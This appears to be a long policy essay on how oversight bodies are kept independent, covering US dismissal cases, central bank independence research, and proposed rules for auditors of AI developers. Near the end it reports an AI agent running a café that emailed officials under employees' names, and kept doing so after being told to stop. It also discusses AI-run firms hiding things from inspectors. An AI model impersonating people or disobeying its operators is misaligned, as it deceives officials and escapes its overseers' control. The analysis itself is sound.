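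Both rules restrain a president who wants an agency to act, but one who wants it to do nothing can fire enough members to disable it. The rules might therefore stop a president from turning the FTC against a company he dislikes, yet they could make it easier for him to protect a company he favours, which is at least as serious a danger for an overseer.

Procedural rules probably carry less legal risk than limits on dismissal, but they still carry some. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply to agencies generally. The Court might be less receptive to a special voting rule that is visibly meant to restrain the president. The president could also veto such a rule, so it would be hardest to pass when a president is already abusing its absence.

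### Firing the inspectors general

Congress created the modern system of inspectors general in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to look for fraud, waste and abuse inside government departments. The president has always been able to dismiss inspectors general, and Congress has relied on publicity to discourage dismissals. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 required the president to give Congress written reasons 30 days before a removal. During his first term, Trump removed some inspectors general, saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the reasons to be "detailed and case-specific", as Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* recounts.

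The notice period is supposed to give Congress time to object and to ask what the inspector was investigating. Specific reasons are easier to check than a general claim of lost confidence. If a president claims an inspector missed deadlines, for instance, Congress can ask for the dates.

On 24 January 2025, his fifth day back in office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice or reasons. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their departments cut off their access to buildings and computers. The White House later called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the notice and reasons but had received no answer by September, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

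Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later, and that losing 30 days in office was not an irreparable harm that would justify reinstatement.

Trump also failed to give Cook proper notice, but she kept her post. The main difference is that he would still need a good reason to dismiss Cook after a hearing, whereas he could dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason he was willing to put in writing. If a court treats the notice rule as worth only 30 days in office, a president has little legal reason to follow it.

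| Official | Limit on dismissal in the statute | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The president can dismiss at will |
| Federal Reserve governor | Cause | The president needs a substantial reason and must hear the governor first |
| Inspector general | 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons | Reyes found a violation but refused reinstatement |

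Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The two sides reported back to her on 13 July 2026. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she then told them to state by 3 August their grounds for seeking a ruling without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of 24 August. Back pay would compensate the inspectors, but it would come from public funds, so it would cost the president nothing personally.

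The choice of successors also affects an office's independence. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reports that the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general for Veterans Affairs. She had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, whose work she would now have to examine. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as inspector general for the Labor Department. Prior ties don't prove that either would be lenient, but an audit firm would raise doubts about its independence if it chose a client's recent adviser to lead that client's audit.

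Trump also replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices. One was René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. The law requires such replacements to come from an inspector general's office, which keeps out complete outsiders but doesn't stop a president from passing over people who have complained to Congress.

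Congress could try to give inspectors general for-cause protection. They mostly investigate and report, so they are closer than the FTC to the kind of body for which Roberts left that possibility open. But they sit inside executive departments, and Reyes treated the president's power to remove them as undisputed. A safer option would be to give more of the work to GAO, which belongs to Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. However, GAO would find it harder to learn what happens inside a department, because its auditors don't work there every day.

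### A protection that governments cannot repeal alone

European Union law still protects some regulators from early dismissal. Hungary's experience shows the strength and limits of this protection. In 2008 Hungary appointed András Jóri to a six-year term as data protection commissioner, responsible for checking how companies and the government used personal information. At the start of 2012 it replaced his office with a new authority and ended his term early.

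The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2014 that cutting Jóri's term short had violated the independence required by EU law. Hungary could reorganize the office, but it had to respect his term. The judges reasoned that officials who could lose their posts early might do what politicians wanted before being asked. Politicians could then influence these officials without threatening or dismissing them, which would make the influence harder for outsiders to notice.

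Current EU law lets governments dismiss data protection officials only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. A Hungarian government can't remove that limit through its own parliament, whereas the US Supreme Court can strike down the statutes that protect American officials, and a later Congress can repeal them. But enforcement in Jóri's case was slow. The ruling came about five months before his term would have ended, and it did not return him to office.

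## Independence in law and independence in practice

András Jóri's legal term was six years, but he served a little over three. Describing one such case is much easier than measuring how often an overseer's formal independence (what the law provides) differs from its actual independence (how free it is in practice). Researchers have studied this longest at central banks. Politicians can put pressure on a central bank's governor through the same channels they can use on an overseer, such as appointment, dismissal and money. A central bank that sets interest rates isn't an overseer in the way an auditor is, though many central banks also supervise banks. Researchers can also compare inflation across countries as an outcome, whereas nobody observes the quality of an audit.

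### How to score a law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each law on 16 questions, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), and deliberately ignored how governments applied it. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1 and a four-year term scores 0.25. A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, while one that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0.

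The index is a weighted average of the answers. This is how it works for Argentina in the 1980s:

| Group of questions | Weight | Argentina's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor: term, appointment, dismissal, other posts | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.117 |
| Policy: who decides it, who wins a conflict, role in the government's budget | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| Objectives: how much priority price stability has | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
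| Limits on lending to the government (eight questions) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.211 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 |

The governor's score of 0.58 is the average of four answers: 0.25 for a four-year term, 0.25 for appointment by the executive as a group, 0.83 for protection against dismissal over policy, and 1 for a ban on holding another government post. Argentina's total was slightly above the median for both rich and developing countries. West Germany had the highest total, 0.69, and Poland the lowest, 0.10.

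A later, broader index in Romelli's (2024) *Trends in central bank independence* scores 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 on 42 criteria in six groups. It adds criteria on the rest of the central bank's board, the bank's finances and its public reporting. The criteria within each group count equally, and Romelli's *Data on Central Bank Independence* gives the overall score as the average of the six groups. Romelli counted 279 reforms that increased independence and 91 that reduced it. Since 2016, 35 reforms have increased it and only seven have reduced it, so central banks are still gaining independence in law.

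The 1992 index and Romelli's index both add up provisions that in practice depend on one another, as the FTC's did. A country that removed all its central bank governor's protection against dismissal would lose at most 0.05 on the 1992 index, even if the bank's other protections then had little effect. It would lose about 0.012 on Romelli's index, because dismissal of the governor is one of 14 questions in one of six groups.

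### How long governors last

Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. Between 1950 and 1989, Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, or about one every 13 months. No rich country averaged more than 0.20, or one change every five years, but more than half of the developing countries did.

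Independence was expected to suffer seriously once the turnover of central bank governors passed 0.20 to 0.25 changes a year, because governors would then leave sooner than the politicians who appointed them. The term length set by law explained very little of the actual turnover.

Low turnover is harder to interpret, since an obedient governor may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed its governor only once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any rich country in the sample.

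The timing of changes of governor can be more informative than their number. In 1995 Cukierman and Webb proposed a measure called political vulnerability, which is the share of changes of government that are followed within six months by a new central bank governor. Suppose a country elects a new government every five years, and each one promptly installs its own governor. The country's turnover rate is 0.20 a year, which looks safe, but its vulnerability is 100%. Cukierman and Webb linked higher vulnerability to higher and more variable inflation.

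### Which measure predicts inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were not noticeably different. This made independence look like a benefit with no downside, and the finding became one of the best known in the field.

Cukierman and colleagues also found that legal independence predicted lower inflation in rich countries. They measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, so 100% inflation counts as a loss of one half. They estimated that the gap between West Germany's legal score and Belgium's score of 0.17 went with a difference of about three percentage points in that annual loss.

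In developing countries, the score for legal independence did not predict inflation. Canada and Nicaragua both scored 0.45 in the 1980s, when Canada had single-digit inflation and Nicaragua had triple-digit inflation. Turnover of central bank governors was a strong predictor. The predicted annual loss in the value of money was about 11 percentage points higher in a developing country that changed its governor every 20 months than in one that did so every five years.

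Governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation. When Cukierman and colleagues followed countries from one decade to the next, high turnover predicted higher inflation later, and high inflation predicted higher turnover later, which they describe as a vicious circle. Their tests make it less likely that inflation causes all the turnover, but they can't rule out a lasting problem, such as unstable government, that causes both.

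Limits on lending to the government accounted for the entire result for rich countries, and the rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that fixed terms and protection against dismissal work. It also doesn't show that such rules are useless, because rich countries changed governors so rarely that there was little for the rules to prevent.

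### Does independence cause low inflation?

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* sets out the objection that a desire for economic stability may lead countries to make their central banks independent. A public that hates inflation would elect governments that avoid it and also pass laws making the central bank independent, so those laws might add nothing. In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen made the related argument that central banks keep inflation low where the financial industry opposes it and has the political strength to back them.

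Japan's experience supports this view. Its central bank law scored only 0.18 for independence, but its inflation averaged 3% in the 1980s. Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to a finance ministry that had strong influence over the bank and was unusually determined to prevent inflation. They also found that a higher legal score did not significantly slow the growth of central bank lending to the government, even in rich countries. If strict limits on lending kept inflation down directly, they should have slowed lending first.

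Comparing a country before and after a reform only partly solves the problem. Romelli describes the chronic inflation of the 1970s and 1980s as one of two main reasons countries made their central banks more independent. A country that reforms because inflation is high is probably fighting inflation in other ways too.

The results also depend on which countries are studied. Garriga (2016), in *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset*, covered 182 countries and argued that earlier work had relied on unrepresentative samples of developing countries. The link between legal independence and inflation therefore seems real among rich countries in the decades after 1950, but it is weak evidence that passing an independence law elsewhere would lower inflation.

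### How often politicians apply pressure

Governor turnover doesn't measure political pressure on governors who keep their jobs. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, looked for such pressure in analysts' reports on 118 countries from 2010 to 2018, and coded whether each central bank was reportedly resisting or giving in. About 10% of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year, including many with high legal independence. According to Binder's summary of the working paper, 39% faced it at least once, and more than 90% of cases involved demands for easier policy, such as lower interest rates.

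Countries whose central banks were under political pressure had higher and more persistent inflation. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused it, because politicians have more to complain about when a bank is raising interest rates to fight inflation. The count of pressured banks also leaves out those whose governors do what the government wants without being asked, so a country with a completely obedient central bank could appear to have no political pressure.

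### What Nixon's pressure did

Cukierman and colleagues gave the law governing the US Federal Reserve the same score for independence, 0.48, in every decade from the 1950s to the 1980s, but political pressure on the Federal Reserve changed a great deal over those years. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

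A president may call the Federal Reserve's chair for advice in a recession, so contact alone doesn't show pressure. Drechsel therefore relies on the second half of 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and had 34 contacts with the chair, Arthur Burns. Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's diary document the pressure. Drechsel found nothing in the diary that proves Burns gave in, but the votes of the committee that sets interest rates suggest he did. Between Burns's appointment and the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee chose. After the election, 12 of 17 were for easier policy.

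Drechsel put the contacts into a statistical model along with interest rates, prices, output and government finances. He defined a burst of political pressure as an event that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and required such events to explain most of the contacts in late 1971. The model then estimates what usually follows:

- Ten extra contacts in a quarter cut interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years.
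- Half of Nixon's pressure for six months, or 17 contacts, therefore raises prices by about 1.7 × 4%, or roughly 7%, over a decade.
- Output does not increase noticeably, so the president gets higher prices without the stronger economy he wanted.

The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later increase is a finding. The estimates are also imprecise, because even the 68% range excludes zero only at some points, and economists usually require 90% or 95%. The estimated size has been fairly stable, however. *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) put it at more than 8%. In a separate test, a general inflationary shock in 1971 raised prices only briefly, which suggests that other events that year, such as the end of the dollar's link to gold, don't explain the result.

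Publicity seems to make the damage worse. For pressure that newspapers later reported, Drechsel found that the same cut in interest rates raised prices by more than 8% instead of 4%. People who learn that a president is influencing the central bank may expect more inflation, and businesses may then raise prices sooner.

Most of the current pressure on the Federal Reserve is public, so counting private contacts would miss much of it. Drechsel found only nine such contacts between Donald Trump and the chair in the chair's calendars for Trump's first term. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) note that recent episodes have revived concern that governments can get around legal safeguards in practice. But if prices respond as slowly as they did in Drechsel's estimates, the effects of the pressure since 2025 will take years to measure.

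### Regulators other than central banks

In the early 2000s Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the 1992 index to regulatory agencies. His version scores the status of the agency's head and its board, its relations with the government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its powers. Researchers can use it to study whether regulators with strong legal protection are freer in practice. But regulators have no common outcome to compare, as central banks do with inflation, so the answer depends on how researchers measure actual independence.

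Maggetti (2007) surveyed regulators in Western Europe to judge how free they were from politicians and the firms they regulated. He concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Other conditions also mattered, including the agency's age and its membership in a European network of regulators. Hanretty and Koop (2013) instead examined the careers of agency heads, as researchers had done with central bank governors, and found that agencies with more formal independence tended to have more actual independence.

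These findings are compatible. Suppose that 35 of 50 regulators with strong legal protection are independent in practice, compared with 20 of 50 with weak protection. Strong legal protection is then neither sufficient nor necessary for independence, because 15 regulators have it and aren't independent, while 20 are independent without it. But regulators with strong protection are still much more likely to be independent (70% compared with 40%).

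The two studies also measured different kinds of independence. Hanretty and Koop examined how politicians treat an agency's head, which rules on terms and dismissal should affect. Maggetti's measure included an agency's closeness to the firms it regulates, which those rules are less likely to reduce.

### When a written rule binds

Rules against dismissal don't protect overseers from other kinds of pressure. Argentina's central bank governors offered to resign, so their protection against dismissal never applied. Nixon also pressured Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chair, without needing to dismiss him.

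When a politician would have to break a rule, the condition for overseers, p × L > B, also applies to the politician. B is now what the politician gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that someone enforces it, and L is what the politician loses if it is enforced.

Courts affect p and L, and can also reduce B. An order that keeps an official in office during a lawsuit, as in Lisa Cook's case, denies the politician any immediate gain, but a ruling that doesn't reinstate the officials, as in the inspectors general's case, does the politician very little harm.

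Courts act only if someone brings a case, so an overseer needs allies like those who sued over the CFPB. Opposition parties and legislatures can also help. Binder found that pressure on central banks was more likely where governments faced few checks and balances or weak electoral competition.

Breaking a rule can also have consequences for a government without a court's involvement. Investors may sell a country's currency or bonds if its government attacks the central bank, and Cukierman and colleagues suggest that governments hesitate to challenge a governor with a long record of stable prices for fear of upsetting financial markets. This protection depends on how much the government minds the consequences. The article *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* models the conflict as a bargaining game in which a populist government willing to endure a damaging public fight often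 gets concessions without changing the law. Its evidence from more than 9,000 analyst reports indicates that public pressure is far more likely under populist governments. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, likewise found pressure to be about twice as common under populist leaders. The governments most likely to challenge a central bank may therefore also be the least deterred by market reactions.

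## Independence rules for auditors of AI developers

Researchers have almost no record of AI developer audits to study, whereas they can compare central bank laws with decades of practice. The first American state requirement for independent audits of large developers, in Illinois, doesn't take effect until 2028. The evidence is mostly new legal texts and a few voluntary arrangements, and most of these let the developer choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

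### Who checks developers now

Public institutes such as Britain's AISI and its American counterpart test advanced models, largely with the developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews was still secret in September, when advocacy groups asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish it.

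Nonprofit evaluators also test models and review developers' safety practices. One of them, METR, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free model access and computing credits. This policy largely prevents developers from influencing METR through fees, but METR still needs them to give it access, so B in the condition p × L > B can include being invited back.

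Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A similar alliance with a listed company would probably disqualify a firm from auditing that company's accounts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer used Watcher, Apollo would be reviewing its own work whenever it evaluated that developer's monitoring.

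### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its main section requires each developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. From 2028, each developer must also hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with that section and to assess its internal controls. Because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own plan, a developer with a weak plan could pass.

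The act forbids an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", which clearly includes shares but probably not an ordinary consulting contract. An auditor could therefore apparently earn more from advising a developer than from auditing it. The developer can also replace its auditor every year without giving a reason.

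The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking or copying. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to show a court or a second auditor.

The completed report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security information. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy permits. The chance that someone discovers an auditor's silence, p, therefore depends partly on the company that benefits from that silence.

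A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that conceals a violation, so L comes from the auditor's reputation and other laws. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act lets developers follow federal rules instead if those require equivalent audits.

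### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

California approved two laws in September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with state law must first register. Registered auditors may not audit systems they helped to design or operate, and they must avoid any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A person who had a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months may not work on its audit.

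An auditor may not look for a job with the company during the audit, but can accept one the day after it ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have imposed a 12-month wait. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' results suggest that even this wait might have had little effect on leniency, although they estimated the effect of a ban on contacting a former agency, not a ban on employment.

The state can investigate an auditor after a complaint and remove it from the registry, but the law does not provide for routine inspections. The law protects employees of audit firms who report misconduct, which could raise p. Licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence standards by following their profession's code, and the accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This exemption also appears to cover any stricter independence standards the registry's agency adopts later.

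The second law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the same agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. They must disclose changes in their funding each year, and the agency must develop procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest. An earlier version would have created a state commission to set standards for AI auditors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

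Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. SB 813 gives developers some incentive to get an audit, because a completed audit counts as relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. But that gives a developer a reason to want a favourable audit as well as an honest one. California's fuller rules apply to audits of compliance with California law, so they probably don't cover the audits that Illinois requires.

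### The EU and the White House

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks information about compliance or wants to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this, and they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or models. The developer cannot choose or dismiss them, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. However, the Commission decides whether to open an evaluation, so a developer could go for years without one.

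Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

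Under the accord, the board committee would receive the auditor's reports, but The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes no promise to publish them. The committee resembles the audit committees of listed companies, which did not stop opinion shopping in Lennox's American sample.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
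|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Developer | Audited company, from a registry | Assessed company, from designated organizations | Commission | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer, regardless of result | Usually the audited company | Assessed company, regardless of result | Commission | Not specified |
| What other business is barred? | Financial interests in either direction | Relationships that impair independence; auditing one's own work | Operational dependence; other conflicts need managing | Ties to any AI provider | Not specified |
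| Rotation or waiting period? | None | 12 months for staff arriving from the company | None in the law | None in the act | None |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | Developer | Company; the state can remove it from the registry | Company; the state can end its designation | Commission | Developer |
| Who inspects the auditor? | Nobody | State, after a complaint | State reviews designation; no routine inspection | Commission oversees its experts | Nobody |

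### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing models just before release could not have caught some recent incidents, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a test of the finished model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

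Anthropic announced its first terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each of them but has more opportunities to leak secrets.

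Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. These terms are stronger than those of the Illinois act, which doesn't give the auditor a right to publish anything.

The right to publish varies across Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, and those in the middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval. Such a veto can distort the published record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three of ten reviews are unfavourable, and a developer approves all seven favourable ones but only one of the others. Then 12.5% of the published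 reviews would be unfavourable, when the true share is 30%.

Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team relies on Anthropic's laptops and tools, a mild operational dependence that is probably unavoidable if the team is to see sensitive material. Familiarity may be a bigger problem, since Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the evaluators like colleagues. That should help METR discover problems (d), but it could make harsh reports more awkward to write (r). Limiting how long each person stays would address this, but the team would lose some experience.

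Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examiners working inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose staff rotate, and that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Six people could still investigate a few important questions well, but they would have to choose the questions themselves, because a developer can easily steer evaluators who don't have time to look everywhere.

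### Would strict rules leave any auditors?

Business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because they doubted that enough auditors existed. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature without comprehensive standards and qualified auditors, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Chamber also warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. Later versions of the bill delayed its start from 2027 to 2029.

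There is probably a shortage of firms able to audit AI developers, and independence rules can make it worse. Suppose ten firms are able to audit a particular developer. If four sell it consulting, another two own its shares, and two more have lead staff who recently worked there, strict rules would leave only two eligible firms. If one of those is the current auditor, a rule requiring the developer to change firms every few years would leave one possible successor. Large European companies already have this problem when choosing among the Big Four accounting firms.

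The objection that independence rules shrink the pool of auditors applies only to rules that disqualify some of them. The pool wouldn't shrink if a public body assigned auditors, a common fund paid them, their work was inspected and they had a right to publish. It might even grow, because strict auditors would no longer need to fear losing clients. Lawmakers could therefore start with these measures and add rotation or longer waiting periods once more firms exist.

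The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a riskier approach to the shortage. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for some models, but they are excused if they searched early and found nobody qualified. This exemption keeps a shortage from blocking a release, but it also gives companies an incentive to set requirements or offer terms that deter suitable evaluators from applying.

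In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance, rising from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Developers could start with the lower levels while auditors gain experience and build better tools. The levels mainly describe how much an auditor can verify, so separate rules must cover who hires and pays the auditor.

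In 2022, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, drawing partly on the PCAOB. A board that inspected auditors' files would address the last row of the table, where the American texts are weakest. It would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, though checking an auditor's evidence takes fewer people than repeating the audit.

Illinois already has part of what it would need to set up a common fund. The General Assembly directed the state's emergency management agency to divide the cost of administering the act among large developers. With an amendment, the agency could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. It would first need staff who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, or it could end up assigning whichever firm the developers recommend.

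## Which rules would hold against an AI-run organization

People still run the AI developers that Illinois will require to hire auditors. Those people have careers and reputations to protect, and many insulation rules work only because someone has a career or reputation to lose. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most operating decisions and handle most dealings with outsiders, whoever is legally in charge. If a bank were run this way, an examiner who asked for a file or questioned an estimate would usually get her answer from an AI system.

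### The first AI-run businesses

Existing AI-run organizations are tiny. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) describes how the start-up Andon Labs went in about a year from running a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office to running a shop and a café with no human decision-makers. An AI agent called Luna chooses the shop's products and sets its prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget.

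The café has already dealt with several public authorities, not always honestly. The agent emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the sketch for revision. The programmer Willison (2026) objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wants a human to check any message that affects outsiders. An overseer could then also hold that person responsible for what the messages contain.

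Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. That result is of limited significance because Andon Labs legally employs the baristas, so the inspectors could hold an ordinary company responsible. Petersson expects AI systems will be able to run something like Walmart in about two years and a health care business in five. He has an interest in that forecast, and according to Lichtenberg he also told a conference audience that the agents do worse as a business gets more complicated.

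Any judgment about whether a particular insulation rule would hold against an AI-run organization still rests on reasoning about how the rule works. Experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people, and the first AI-run businesses have produced some evidence about how agents keep records and treat officials, but an AI-run café is a poor test of rules designed for banks and listed companies.

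### What changes when an organization needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because institutions depend on their work. If AI systems do the work instead, that dependence ends, and people also have less money and bargaining power to influence institutions deliberately.

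Oversight also depends on people's work. A company that wants to deceive an inspector usually needs several employees to help or at least keep quiet, and any of them may refuse. KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists ended after one of its own partners reported it. If a cover-up involves ten employees and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it involves one employee and a set of AI agents that report nothing, the chance is 5%. Laws that protect whistleblowers can't do much in a company where no one is in a position to report wrongdoing.

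Penalties on staff lose force for the same reason. A manager who hides a file from an examiner risks a fine, a ban from the industry or prison. An AI agent has no savings or freedom to lose, and the café's agent repeated its impersonation even after an instruction to stop. A regulator can still fine the company, and its owners can then retrain or replace the system. But the owners may prefer not to know what the system does, so a law that punishes only people who knew about a deception would often apply to nobody. Lawmakers could instead make owners liable for what their systems tell an overseer, even when the owners didn't know about it.

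The wider forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* is controversial. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for instance, criticizes this and other scenarios in which humans lose power gradually. The point about cover-ups requires only that an organization can mislead its overseer with fewer people involved.

### What each rule assumes about people

An insulation rule can fail at an AI-run organization if it relies on a human motive that nobody there has, or if it blocks a channel of influence that the organization no longer needs.

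| Rule | Channel it blocks | Human motives it relies on | Would an AI-run organization still need the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Selection | Few, apart from the honesty of whoever assigns | Yes, unless it can win over any overseer |
| Ban on non-audit services | Fees | The audit firm's wish for income | Less, if it supplies the overseer's AI tools |
| Rotation | Familiarity | Trust between people, and fear of a successor | Less, if it keeps a record of every overseer |
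| Cooling-off period | Future jobs | The official's wish for a job | Yes, while officials are human |
| Rights of access | Information | Employees' fear of punishment for hiding files | Yes, and it may control the channel more fully |
| Separate funding | Budget | Few, if a formula sets the amount | Yes, through politicians |
| For-cause protection | Dismissal | The overseer's fear of losing the post | Yes, through politicians |

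Cooling-off periods work fairly well against an AI-run firm because they restrict the official, who is still human. Such a firm can also offer jobs. The AI agent Luna hired two full-time workers, and another, Mona, advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants and hired two. A bank run by similar agents could hire a former examiner to represent it before her old agency.

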